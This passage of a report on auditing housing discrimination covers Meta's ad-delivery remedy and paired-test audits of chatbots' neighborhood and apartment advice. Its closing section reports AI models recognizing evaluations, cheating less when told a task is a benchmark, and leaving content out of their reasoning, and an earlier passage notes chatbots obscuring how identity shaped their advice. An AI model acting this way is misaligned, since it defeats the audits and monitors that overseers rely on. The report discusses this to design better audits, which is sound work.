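To estimate how many impressions could come from ads allowed to exceed the limit, the researchers used about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, because Meta publishes data on the size of political ads. These ads had 1.3 billion impressions, most of them from a small number of large campaigns. The 81 percent target for race allows 19 percent of ads to exceed the 10 percent limit. Those ads would account for about 19 percent of impressions if they were a random sample, but 78.9 percent, or 1.03 billion, if they were the largest. Under the 61 percent target for the stricter limit, the largest 39 percent of ads would account for 90.3 percent of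 impressions.

These figures show only what the targets permit and do not measure what Meta did. Housing campaigns may also vary less in size than political ones, although the researchers say Meta's published data on advertisers fit the same general pattern.

The Justice Department announced that Meta had to run the system on every housing ad. Ebadolahi therefore overstates Meta's freedom in writing that it can choose to use the system only on small ads and keep its old delivery system for large ones. But Meta could have let the system work less well on large ads and still met the targets.

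Guidehouse's mid-2024 results are somewhat reassuring, because ads with more than 1,000 impressions did slightly better than all ads with at least 300, as one would expect if the system needs time to correct an ad's delivery. But the group above 1,000 ranges from small landlords' ads to national campaigns, and 14.5 percent of its ads exceeded the 10 percent limit for race. If the ads over the limit were mostly large campaigns, the average home seeker would have had much less protection than the coverage figure suggests.

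Guidehouse had the impression counts for each ad, so it could have calculated what share of all impressions came from ads over the limit, but it reported only the share of ads over the limit. The external evaluation recommends that a reviewer compare the sizes of the ads that pass and the ads that fail, and that regulators set separate targets for small and large campaigns.

### Splitting the budget by group

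The same researchers tested a simpler way to balance an audience. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the combined results with those of a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system, again in 36 experiments. In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

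With separate budgets, a platform that predicts a low click rate among Black users can't spend their share of the money on white users. It can still look for the cheapest viewers within each group, which may explain the better reach. Unlike Meta's system, the method is also easy for advertisers to understand and lets them see what they spend on each group.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, however. If it costs 3 cents to reach a woman and 2 cents to reach a man, $10 for each group reaches 333 women and 500 men. To reach 400 of each, the advertiser would have to spend $12 on women and $8 on men, and either know the prices in advance or adjust the budgets during the campaign.

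A landlord can't easily do any of this alone. Most landlords don't know the race of the people they are advertising to, and Meta doesn't let housing advertisers target by sex. Covering every combination of Meta's two categories for sex and four for race would also take eight campaigns, or 16 if each were split again into households with and without children. With eight campaigns, a $20 budget would leave $2.50 for each.

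The researchers therefore suggest that Meta split the budgets for advertisers, using its existing method for estimating race. Meta has tools that automatically divide a budget among campaigns, so the engineering might not be difficult. The legal problem could be harder, because Meta would have to assign each user to a campaign by race, which its current system avoids. A court might consider that disparate treatment even if the purpose was to include everyone. The estimates would also put some people in the wrong campaign.

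Budget splitting is mainly useful as a comparison, because it shows that a more balanced audience doesn't have to be as expensive as Meta's system makes it. The researchers don't present it as a finished solution, but their result could help a plaintiff at the third step of a disparate impact case, because a platform would find it harder to argue that every alternative is too costly.

The researchers also suggest letting users turn off Meta's predictions of relevance for housing, job and credit ads while keeping them for ordinary products. Someone looking for an apartment would then not depend on Meta's guess about which apartments might interest them. This would not remove skew caused by rival bids, and it would help only the people who found and used the setting.

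### The remedy after June 2026

The court's order bound Meta for four years. In a joint letter to the judge, the Justice Department and Meta gave its end date as June 27, 2026, and there is no public sign that they extended it. Besides covering ad delivery, the order required Meta to limit targeting options and keep its searchable library of housing ads, so those court requirements ended the same day. The government's promise not to sue Meta over the same issues also lasted only as long as the agreement. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but a new challenge to its ad delivery would need a new case.

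Public reporting seems to have stopped much earlier. The Justice Department's page about the case, last updated on January 21, 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports. The last is from October 2024 and was revised that December. A separate Justice Department page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, is dated January 24, 2025. Reviews were due every four months, so five more full reporting periods passed between September 2024 and April 2026, but no report on any of them appears to be public.

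Without published reports for the settlement's last 22 months, the public can't tell whether coverage kept improving. Meta may still have met its targets, and Guidehouse may have kept working. The settlement required Guidehouse to send its findings to Meta and the government, not to publish them. But Austin, Meta's civil rights chief at the time, had written in December 2023 that the company would post the reports on its website "on an ongoing basis".

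It is also unclear whether the system is still running, because Meta has not publicly said whether it switched the system off or kept it on after the order ended. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded a version of Meta's help page from August 27, 2026 that still covered rejected employment, housing and financial ads. In undated instructions for developers, Meta requires advertisers to declare housing campaigns and follow restrictions on their audiences. These pages show that Meta has kept the housing category and some targeting limits, but they don't show whether the system is running, because it works inside the auction, where neither advertisers nor users can see it.

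An outsider could check whether the system is off by repeating the 2025 experiment. If it is, an ad declared as housing should reach about the same audience as an identical undeclared ad. The experiment's test for race used 18 pairs of ads at $20 per ad, for a total of $720.

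## What paired tests of chatbots have found about housing advice

An auditor can run a paired test on a chatbot by sending two requests that are identical except for the user's race. When researchers asked open-ended questions about where to live, many models recommended different areas to people of different races, often areas where the user's own group was already concentrated. But when a researcher gave newer models a fixed list of apartments to choose from, changing the name or mentioning a housing voucher made almost no difference to their choices.

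### The first audit of neighborhood advice

Liu, So and colleagues carried out the first such audit in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024). They sent 168,000 requests to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The requests concerned renting or buying homes in the ten largest American cities where most residents belong to racial or ethnic minorities. They varied the user's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income.

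In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 consistently steered Black and white users to neighborhoods where their own group was the majority, particularly in more segregated cities. They later extended the audit to more models. When users didn't mention their race, GPT-4's recommendations most resembled those for white users, a pattern Liu and colleagues call "default whiteness".

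Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 directed minority users to areas with less opportunity. They scored each area with an index of seven census figures, including median income, median rent, home ownership and poverty. They calculated how many standard deviations each figure was above or below average, reversed the sign for measures of hardship such as poverty, and added the seven results.

The index counts high rent as a sign of opportunity, so an expensive area scores well even for people who can't afford it. This makes another of the audit's findings harder to interpret. GPT-4 often sent voucher holders to low-scoring areas, but some of those areas may have been within the voucher's limits. Affordability is a weaker explanation for the gap by race, because a user's race doesn't show what they can afford.

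### How a rank correlation measures steering

Samad and colleagues, who work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. All of them date from 2024 or early 2025, and the researchers ran them without internet access. They told each model to act as an experienced real estate agent and suggest five ZIP codes to a homebuyer moving from out of state. The buyer was Black, Hispanic or white, or had no stated race. The researchers asked with three levels of context:

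- The bare request gave only the city and the buyer's race.
- The second level added one of four sets of preferences. For example, one family wanted a quiet area with good schools, safety and a sense of community. Another set described buyers with a fixed budget who wanted to live within 30 minutes' drive of downtown.
- The third level also told the model to infer the buyer's likely priorities and use them to choose the ZIP codes. The researchers wanted to see whether this would reduce steering.

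The request had nine versions. One was bare, four included preferences, and four included preferences and the extra instruction. The researchers sent each version 20 times for each of the four kinds of buyer in each city (Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York). That produced 2,880 answers per model and 20,160 in all.

To measure steering, they compared each ZIP code's racial makeup with how often a model recommended it. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists. It equals 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a model gives a Black buyer five ZIP codes in each of 20 answers, and only six ZIP codes ever appear among those 100 recommendations:

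| ZIP code | Black share of residents | Rank by Black share | Times recommended | Rank by recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| B | 50% | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 3 | 17 | 4 |
| D | 20% | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| E | 10% | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| F | 5% | 6 | 15 | 5 |

When there are no ties, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the difference between a ZIP code's two ranks and n is the number of ZIP codes. Every difference in the table is 1, so the squares add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36 ÷ 210 = 0.83. The model recommended ZIP codes with more Black residents more often.

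That figure alone doesn't prove steering. If the white buyer's answers also gave 0.83, the model would have favored those ZIP codes regardless of race. A paired test has to measure the difference between the two buyers' correlations, but Samad and colleagues calculated each correlation separately and mainly reported how a buyer's recommendations related to the share of residents from the buyer's own group. In Houston, with the third level of context, some models favored whiter ZIP codes for Black and Hispanic buyers too, so the positive correlations for white buyers there are weak evidence that the models treated white buyers differently.

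The measure can also miss steering. It appears to include only ZIP codes that a model recommended at least once. In some cities, Gemini's answers for white buyers varied too little for the researchers to calculate a correlation. A model that gave every white buyer the same five mostly white ZIP codes might be steering as strongly as possible but would get no score.

Some of the correlations rest on very few ZIP codes. The largest in the study is 0.90, for Mistral's recommendations to Black buyers in Los Angeles. Its p-value of 0.002 implies that Mistral recommended only about eight ZIP codes. Reordering two or three of them could have lowered the correlation considerably.

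### What changed when buyers stated preferences

The researchers tested each racial group with seven models in four cities, or 28 combinations at each level of context. Their tables contain these numbers of statistically significant correlations:

| Context | Black buyers: toward own group / away | Hispanic buyers: toward own group / away | White buyers: toward own group / away |
|---|---|---|---|
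| Race only | 6 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| Race and preferences | 6 / 2 | 1 / 5 | 10 / 1 |
| Race, preferences and inferred priorities | 5 / 0 | 1 / 4 | 10 / 0 |

With 84 tests in each row and a 5 percent significance threshold, chance alone would produce about four significant results per row. The totals are 18, 25 and 20, so chance can't easily explain the overall pattern, though any single result could be a false positive.

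Samad and colleagues conclude that adding preferences to the request often increased the number of models that steered. The totals support this, but the increase came from correlations away from a buyer's own group, mostly for Hispanic buyers. The number of correlations toward a buyer's own group stayed at 17 overall, though it rose from six to ten for white buyers.

Part of the increase may also be statistical. The requests with preferences produced four times as many answers as the bare ones, and usually a wider range of ZIP codes, so a weaker correlation could reach significance. In New York, Llama's correlation for white buyers fell from 0.74 with the bare request to 0.27 with preferences, but the table counts both as steering.

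When the families in Chicago wanted good schools, parks and safety, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet guided the Black families to majority-Black ZIP codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on the opportunity index. They mostly gave white and Hispanic families, and those with no stated race, North Side ZIP codes with higher scores. This is the clearest evidence that a preference can mean different things for different buyers. The comparison is close to a paired test of human agents because all the families wanted the same things.

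Outside Houston, requests with a fixed budget and a commute limit generally produced no steering. These criteria leave less room for interpretation than "a strong sense of community", which may make a model less likely to rely on the buyer's race.

Telling models to infer the buyer's priorities did not reliably reduce steering, and a user who adds this instruction can't know what effect it will have. It often weakened the correlations for Black buyers, but for white buyers it strengthened some and weakened others. For Hispanic buyers, the steering disappeared in Chicago and reversed direction in New York.

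### The same model in another city

The results also depended on the city. With the bare request, three models in Los Angeles steered Black buyers toward ZIP codes with more Black residents. Only one model did so in each of the other cities, and in Houston that model was Claude. When the researchers added preferences, no model steered Black buyers toward those ZIP codes in Houston, and Llama and Grok steered them away. The recommendations steered Hispanic buyers in Houston away from Hispanic areas at all three levels.

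Samad and colleagues suggest that gentrification may have weakened the link between race and neighborhood in Houston, while Chicago's segregation is more entrenched. They did not test this explanation, and four cities are too few to separate the effect of gentrification from that of other differences between them. The evidence better supports their practical conclusion that an auditor who tests a model only in Houston can't assume the results hold in Los Angeles.

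Stating race outright is the most debatable part of these experiments. In the usual test, a human agent learns a tester's race from appearance, voice or name. A model that reads "Black homebuyer" with no other information might treat race as part of what the buyer wants. Samad and colleagues reply that the buyer never asks for race to affect the recommendation, but they acknowledge that real users are more likely to reveal race indirectly, or through details that a chatbot remembers from earlier conversations.

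These researchers tested the underlying models, not the consumer apps built on them. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes an informal test of ChatGPT by Elizabeth Delmelle, a planning professor at the University of Pennsylvania. ChatGPT advised her not to raise small children in most of Philadelphia's Kensington neighborhood and to look only at certain streets in Kingsessing. Delmelle then said that she was helping a Black family and asked whether this changed the advice. ChatGPT now recommended Kingsessing, citing its history as a majority-Black neighborhood, and called Kensington a fine option too. This result comes from one conversation, and her question suggested that the advice might change.

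### Choosing from a fixed list of apartments

In an open-ended audit, nobody knows which homes the model could have recommended instead. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, solved this by giving the model a list to choose from. Lo wrote 150 scenarios about apartment hunters in New York, each with a budget, a minimum number of bedrooms, a maximum commute and a statement of what mattered most. For each scenario, Lo assembled 120 real listings with their rents, numbers of bedrooms and calculated public transit commutes. Forty listings met all the renter's requirements, and each of the other 80 failed exactly one. The model had to choose five of the 120.

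Lo sent each request in four versions, with the same listings in the same order:

- The first version contained no identity cue.
- The second was signed with a name that Americans tend to associate with white people.
- The third had a name that they tend to associate with Black people.
- The fourth said that the renter had a CityFHEPS voucher, a New York City subsidy that covers part of the rent. City law forbids landlords to discriminate against people because they use one.

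Lo repeated every version three times. OpenAI's inexpensive gpt-5.6-luna received all 150 scenarios, while its more capable gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-opus-5 each received 60. With direct requests, 1.8 percent of gpt-5.6-luna's recommendations broke a requirement, compared with 66.6 percent of random choices from the pool. The other two models did about as well as gpt-5.6-luna.

Lo then compared each version with an identity cue to the neutral one on broken requirements, rent, commute and the share of recommendations that were plainly worse than another listing. After a correction for the number of tests, 47 of the 48 comparisons showed no statistically significant effect. In the full set of scenarios, for example, white-sounding names changed gpt-5.6-luna's rent measure by $5.32 a month and Black-sounding names by $7.82.

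The exception favored the renter. When the request mentioned a voucher, claude-opus-5 chose apartments that cost $27.60 a month less relative to the benchmark. This could be a sensible response to a renter with limited means. The effect was also smaller than replicate noise (the difference between a model's answers to identical requests), so Lo, following a rule fixed in advance, did not count it as bias.

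To compare the results more directly with the steering audits, Lo looked up the census tract of every recommended apartment and made 105 further comparisons of income, rent and racial makeup. None of the differences was significant after correction. In direct requests to gpt-5.6-luna, the typical recommended tract was 4.2 percent Black in the neutral version and 4.7 percent Black with either set of names.

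For gpt-5.6-luna, the test would probably have detected a real difference of $50 a month in rent, because the p-value of 0.69 for the $5.32 difference implies a standard error of about $14. Lo's warning that the test might miss an effect of that size therefore seems too cautious for this model. About 3 percent of all answers were unusable, and with gpt-5.6-luna unusable answers were more common in the neutral version than in the versions with Black-sounding names. Lo recalculated gpt-5.6-luna's results under the most extreme assumptions about the missing answers, and every resulting range still included zero.

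The larger limitation is the choice of neighborhoods. The median rent in Lo's sample was 1.76 times what recent movers without rent assistance typically paid in New York. The recommended tracts had a median household income of about $158,000 and were 38 percent nonwhite, compared with about $82,000 and 76 percent for the typical tract in the city. A model can't steer anyone toward a neighborhood missing from the pool, so these results offer little evidence about the cheaper parts of the market.

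### Cheaper apartments with shorter commutes

Models that treated renters equally did not necessarily give them good advice. Lo calls a recommendation dominated if another suitable listing in the pool is at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms, and better on at least one of them. Suppose a model recommends a one-bedroom for $3,300 that is 30 minutes from work, although the pool includes a one-bedroom for $2,400 that is 26 minutes away. The renter's stated criteria give no reason to prefer the first apartment.

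In the full set of scenarios, 39.0 percent of gpt-5.6-luna's recommendations were dominated. On the smaller set, the figures were 39.4 percent for gpt-5.6-sol and 34.3 percent for claude-opus-5. The better listing was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer. The models did better than random choices, which would have been dominated 55.1 percent of the time. Recommending a dominated apartment isn't necessarily a mistake, but it needs a justification, such as better light or a more reliable landlord.

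The share of dominated recommendations says as much about the pool as about the model. When Lo changed the number of listings and the proportion that were suitable, gpt-5.6-luna's results changed as follows:

| Listings in pool | Suitable listings | Dominated recommendations | Extra monthly rent over benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | About 89 | 51.1% | $551 |
| 120 | About 60 | 48.5% | $561 |
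| 120 | 40 | 39.2% | $564 |
| 60 | 30 | 28.0% | $547 |
| 60 | 20 | 17.6% | $518 |

The rate rises with the number of suitable listings, because each added listing could beat the model's choice. An auditor therefore can't fairly compare 39 percent from one study with 20 percent from another unless the two used similar pools of listings. The extra rent hardly changed, so it is a better figure to compare, although it also comes from an expensive part of the market.

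The models' recommendations responded to renters' stated priorities. When Lo changed one sentence to say that rent mattered more than commute, instead of the reverse, gpt-5.6-luna's typical recommendation became $646 a month cheaper and 12 minutes farther from work. It still cost $606 more than the five cheapest suitable apartments in the pool. An explicit instruction to minimize rent and use commute only to break near-ties made no material difference.

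Longer lists made the task harder. In pools that contained only suitable listings, the cheapest one appeared in 93.7 percent of answers when there were 10 listings and 53.5 percent when there were 80. Lo advises developers to use ordinary code for any rule that code can follow exactly, such as sorting by rent, and to reserve the model for understanding requests and explaining results.

These models would get a nearly perfect result on a test that only compared identity groups, even though renters in every group were missing much cheaper apartments. Human paired tests have the same limitation, because the testers' reports match if an agent hides the best apartment from both of them. With a fixed pool, the auditor can see what the model left out and whether it left out the same things for everyone.

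### Why both audits can be right

A model that names ZIP codes from memory relies on associations learned from text about American cities, and much of that text reflects segregation. If writing about Chicago's South Side often mentions Black families, a request about a Black buyer may make the model more likely to name South Side ZIP codes. Nobody has traced this process inside the models that Samad and colleagues tested, but it would explain why their results depended on both the buyer and the city.

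Lo had already decided where to look. Each listing came with a rent and a commute, the renter had stated clear requirements, and the model only had to compare numbers. A name at the end of the request added little to that task. Steering could therefore occur when a model thinks of places to recommend and be absent when it ranks places that someone else has chosen. Lo offers this as a possibility, not a finding, because the two audits also differed in other ways:

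| Feature | Open-ended audit | Fixed-pool audit |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name five ZIP codes | Choose five of 120 listings |
| Identity cue | Stated race | Name or voucher |
| User | Homebuyer | Renter |
| Other information | None, or a short set of preferences | Budget, bedrooms, commute limit and main priority |
| City | Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles, New York | New York |
| Models | Seven from 2024 and early 2025 | Three newer models, tested in 2026 |
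| Main outcome | Correlation with an area's racial makeup | Rent, commute and dominated listings |

The choice of city can't be the whole explanation, because Samad and colleagues found significant correlations in New York for all three groups. The choice of main outcome can't be either, because Lo also checked the racial makeup of the recommended tracts.

The cue could matter a great deal. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that highly explicit cues produce stronger bias than subtler ones, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that changing the cue can reverse a gap. Lo's voucher holders stated their situation outright and still got much the same apartments, but that result may not hold for race.

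Newer models may also steer less. Lo did not ask them open-ended questions, so the audit provides no evidence either way.

### Does a supplied list prevent steering?

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 16 models a list of 20 neighborhoods in each of ten cities. The user said they were Black or white and were moving to the city, then asked for five neighborhoods from the list in which to rent or buy.

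Fifteen of the 16 models recommended neighborhoods to white users that scored higher on the same opportunity index that Liu and colleagues had used. The gaps ranged from 0.86 to 3.21 points. Since the index adds seven scores, a gap of 3.21 means that white users' neighborhoods were better by an average of about 0.46 standard deviations on each one. The exception was the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, which had a gap of almost zero. Larger models within a family tended to have bigger gaps, so there is little reason to assume that the gaps will disappear on their own as models become more capable.

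Jung and colleagues also tested whether questionnaires designed to measure human prejudice predict how models behave, and found that they don't. Models that appeared less racist on the questionnaire tended to show larger gaps in their housing recommendations. Asking a model to explain its advice is also unreliable, so auditors have to compare the recommendations themselves. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) found that a user's identity influenced chatbots' recommendations, and that the chatbots obscured this when asked about it.

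The list in Jung and colleagues' experiment contained only names. The models had no rents or commutes to compare, and the user gave no budget, so race was almost the only information about what might suit that person. Lo's pool and requests, by contrast, included many numbers. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) provide evidence in *What's in a Name?* that this difference matters. They asked models for advice about a named person in situations such as negotiating the price of a car, and the advice was systematically worse for names associated with Black people and women. Adding a relevant number to the request counteracted the gap, while descriptive details had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened it.

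The same distinction fits the results for homebuyers. When buyers gave a budget and a commute limit, the chatbots did little steering outside Houston, but when buyers asked for safety and community, the chatbots sent Black families in Chicago to different ZIP codes. The distinction also fits an earlier part of that project, in which the National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) had models write descriptions of 800 real properties from ZIP codes with different racial majorities. The tone hardly varied, but this is weak support because property descriptions are almost always positive.

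The strongest evidence that detailed numbers don't always prevent bias comes from mortgage lending. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave several generations of models real loan application data and changed only the applicant's race, which they either stated or signaled through a name and location. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and the gap was larger for riskier loans. Simple changes to the instructions reduced the bias. Race may have affected these decisions more because the models were judging applicants, while Lo's models were judging apartments.

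Together, these experiments suggest that race influences a model's answers most when a request leaves room for judgment about the person, and least when the model compares options on clear numerical criteria. That explanation fits the evidence better than the idea that any fixed list prevents steering, but the studies used different models and tasks.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

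Lo proposes testing the same models on three tasks, using the same renters and identity cues in each. The model would rank a fixed pool, search a database to assemble its own pool, and recommend neighborhoods without any list. If race made a difference only in the third task, the likely cause would be the model's freedom to choose where to look.

The experiment would be more informative if it also varied the cue, using stated race in some requests and names in others. If stated race changed the model's choices in all three tasks and names changed them in none, the difference in cues would explain most of the disagreement between the two audits. If both cues changed its choices only in the open-ended task, the difference in tasks would explain the disagreement. To test whether the numbers matter, the researcher could remove the rents and commutes from some pools, leaving only the neighborhood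 names, as Jung and colleagues did.

Everything else would have to stay the same, including the city and the measures of racial makeup and opportunity in the recommended areas. The pool would also need apartments from a wider range of neighborhoods than Lo's sample contained. Testing an older model too would help show whether newer ones have improved. Llama 3.1 is a good candidate because its weights are public, so researchers can still run the version that steered some buyers in the earlier audit.

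The result would affect how developers build housing assistants. If racial differences arise when a model chooses where to search, a listing site could use ordinary code to find every suitable apartment and have the model rank only those. If the user's stated race still changed the ranking, the site would also need to remove it from the request before sending the request to the model.

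## Designing an audit of a chatbot that recommends options

Heckman and Siegelman objected that in paired testing, two human testers always differ in something the coordinator hasn't matched, such as confidence. Testing a chatbot avoids this problem because an auditor can send two requests that are identical except for the identity cue. Each request can start a new session, so the first has no effect on the second. If the auditor also supplies the listings, the available apartments can't change between requests. The auditor can also go beyond pairs and send the same request with ten different names, with a voucher, and with no cue.

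Repeating requests is also cheap. Lo spent $57.01 to send 9,945 requests, more than the number of paired tests in HUD's 2012 national study. But those requests covered only 150 invented renters, and Lo treats that number as the sample size for judging the effect of identity. Sending one renter's request 1,000 times measures precisely how the chatbot responds to that renter but gives almost no information about how it responds to others.

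### Separating a real difference from replicate noise

A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time because it chooses words partly at random. Human agents are inconsistent too, which is why HUD's researchers sent two testers of the same race to some providers in 2000. An auditor can measure a chatbot's inconsistency in every test by repeating the requests.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot for five Chicago neighborhoods to rent in, sending 20 requests with one name and 20 with another. Each set of requests with the same cue, here a name, is called an identity arm. The auditor calculates each neighborhood's share of the 100 recommendations in each arm, then adds up the absolute differences between the arms and halves the total, the same calculation used for Meta's variance. The resulting distance ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the arms have no neighborhood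 in common. In this example it is 0.22. The auditor then sends the request with the first name another 20 times, and the distance between the two batches with that name is 0.19.

Most of the 0.22 could therefore be noise. A permutation test shows whether all of it could be:

1. Put the 40 answers from the two arms in one pile and remove their labels.
2. Deal them at random into two piles of 20 and calculate the distance between the piles.
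3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Count how many of the random deals produce a distance of at least 0.22.

If the name made no difference, the real labels are one more random deal. Suppose 1,800 of the 10,000 deals reach 0.22. The p-value is then about 0.18, so the auditor has no good evidence that the name mattered.

The same two figures could lead to the opposite conclusion in a larger audit. Suppose the auditor tests 100 renters in this way, and 0.22 and 0.19 are the averages. The auditor shuffles labels only within each renter's answers, so answers about a studio never mix with answers about a family house. If the shuffled distances for one renter typically vary by 0.035 around 0.19, the average for 100 renters varies by only about 0.0035. The gap between 0.22 and 0.19 is more than eight times that amount, so almost certainly none of the 10,000 shuffles would reach 0.22.

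If 16 neighborhoods come up about equally often and the name shifts all of them by similar amounts, a true distance of about 0.14 would produce a measured distance of about 0.22. Subtracting the noise of 0.19 from 0.22 would give only 0.03, because noise and a real difference don't simply add up. An auditor who wants to know the size of the effect needs more answers per renter. With 400 answers in each arm instead of 20, the noise would fall from 0.19 to about 0.04.

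Distance also doesn't show which group got the worse recommendations. To find out, the auditor can run the same shuffles on a measure that can be higher for one group than the other, such as the average rent or opportunity score of the recommended neighborhoods.

Lo used 10,000 shuffles of this kind and found one significant result, that claude-opus-5 saved voucher holders $27.60 on average. But a separate rule excluded that result because it was smaller than the variation between repeated answers, typically about $81. The rule keeps auditors from overstating small effects, but it can also dismiss real ones, because it compares an average difference with the noise in single answers. If a landlord's quotes vary randomly by $81 but average $27.60 higher for Black applicants, the landlord is still charging them more. It makes more sense to use the permutation test to determine whether a gap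 exists, and to decide separately, in advance, how large a gap must be to matter.

An auditor can also use that limit to find that a chatbot passes. A nonsignificant result may only mean that the audit was too small. In an equivalence test, the auditor concludes that there is no important difference only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval falls within the limit. Lo used a limit of $50 a month to show that a more explicit instruction to minimize rent didn't help gpt-5.6-luna. The effect was $3.48, with an interval from −$11 to $18. Lo didn't apply this test to names, but the published p-values imply that the same model would have passed it for both sets of names. The choice of limit is a policy question, since $50 a month adds up to $600 a year.

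### Choosing an identity cue

Human testers bring their identity with them, but an auditor of a chatbot has to decide how to signal it. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Manuel Tonneau and colleagues compared four ways of doing so, using 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, and also asked each model to guess the user's race:

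| Cue | How the request signaled a Black user | Llama guessed "Black" | GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A stored note that the user is Black | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | The request in African American Vernacular English | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name | A stored note with a first name such as Tyrone | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | A past chat between a Black user and a model | Under 2% | Under 2% |

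The researchers wrote the names and labels as if they came from a chatbot's memory, following OpenAI's earlier study of user names in ChatGPT.

The choice of cue often changed the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that an audit with only one cue would get the direction of the racial gap wrong about a third of the time, taking the direction most cues agreed on as correct. The way a request signaled race also affected the answers more than which race it signaled. Two groups' answers under the same cue had an average correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for one group's answers under different cues. (These correlations compare how each cue changed the answers from those to a request with no cue.)

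Some of these reversals probably involve small gaps, because names and earlier conversations usually produced nearly equal results for Black and white users. The models could answer only "yes", "no" or a number, and none of the questions was about housing. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat Lo's test of names as a test of race in general, or to assume that audits that stated race outright show what happens to most users.

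Two other studies found stronger effects from explicit labels. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models' net bias dropped when a name replaced a label. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that telling a model that someone speaks a dialect increased bias more than writing in the dialect did, although earlier research on demographic labels had found the opposite.

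A cue can also change an answer without revealing the user's race to the model. OLMo never predicted that a user writing in African American Vernacular English was Black, yet dialect produced larger gaps in OLMo than in the other two models, so OLMo was apparently responding to the wording itself. A Black user who writes in this dialect still gets different advice, but the difference looks more like disparate impact than disparate treatment.

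Names pose a similar problem. Lo rotated names from published lists so that no single name could determine the result, but acknowledged that the Black-sounding names also suggest a lower social class. Using a different list of names barely changed Tonneau and colleagues' results, so an auditor learns more by adding another type of cue than by adding more names.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users give and reporting the results for each separately. They also recommend checking beforehand how strongly each cue signals the trait, much as HUD's coders did for human testers in 2012. A weak cue can still be useful, since it may be the only kind that most users give, but equal results from a weak cue are little evidence of how the chatbot would treat someone whose race it knew.

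### When a model recognizes the test

A human agent normally can't tell a tester from a customer, but a chatbot may recognize a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of the tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

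*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the warning, studied whether monitors can catch AI agents that do something undesirable during long tasks. AISI was testing alignment rather than fairness, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show that a chatbot would recognize a request for apartments as a test, or that it would hide a bias if it did.

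A model's recognition of a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried to measure this in a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the results very tentative. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, by the company's own scoring. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company published this figure without estimating how the model's behavior changed.

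A model could easily recognize a fairness audit, because ordinary users don't send thousands of neatly worded requests that all mention "a Black homebuyer." If the model answers more carefully when requests look like a test, the audit will understate the gap that real users experience. A clear gap would then be more convincing than a finding of no gap, as with the audits that had to guess users' race from surnames. But the model could also overcorrect and give minority users better answers than usual, and the audit could then find a gap that real users don't experience.

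An auditor can adapt peralice's method by adding a line to half the requests saying that they are part of a fairness test. If the racial gap changes, the model answers differently when it recognizes a test, and the auditor should distrust results from any requests that look artificial. If the gap stays the same, the model may answer the same way whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognized the test without the extra line. Requests with typos, irrelevant details and follow-up questions are harder for the model to distinguish from real ones.

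An auditor shouldn't assume that a name had no effect just because the model's written reasoning never mentions it. According to 凤凰网's account of the AISI tests, recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though AISI found this only when the models were explicitly told to do so.

### Replacing the eligible audience

Meta's variance compares the people who saw an ad with the people who could have seen it. A chatbot conversation has no eligible audience, because the chatbot answers only the person who asked. Recommending a neighborhood to that person also doesn't use up a space that could have gone to someone else.

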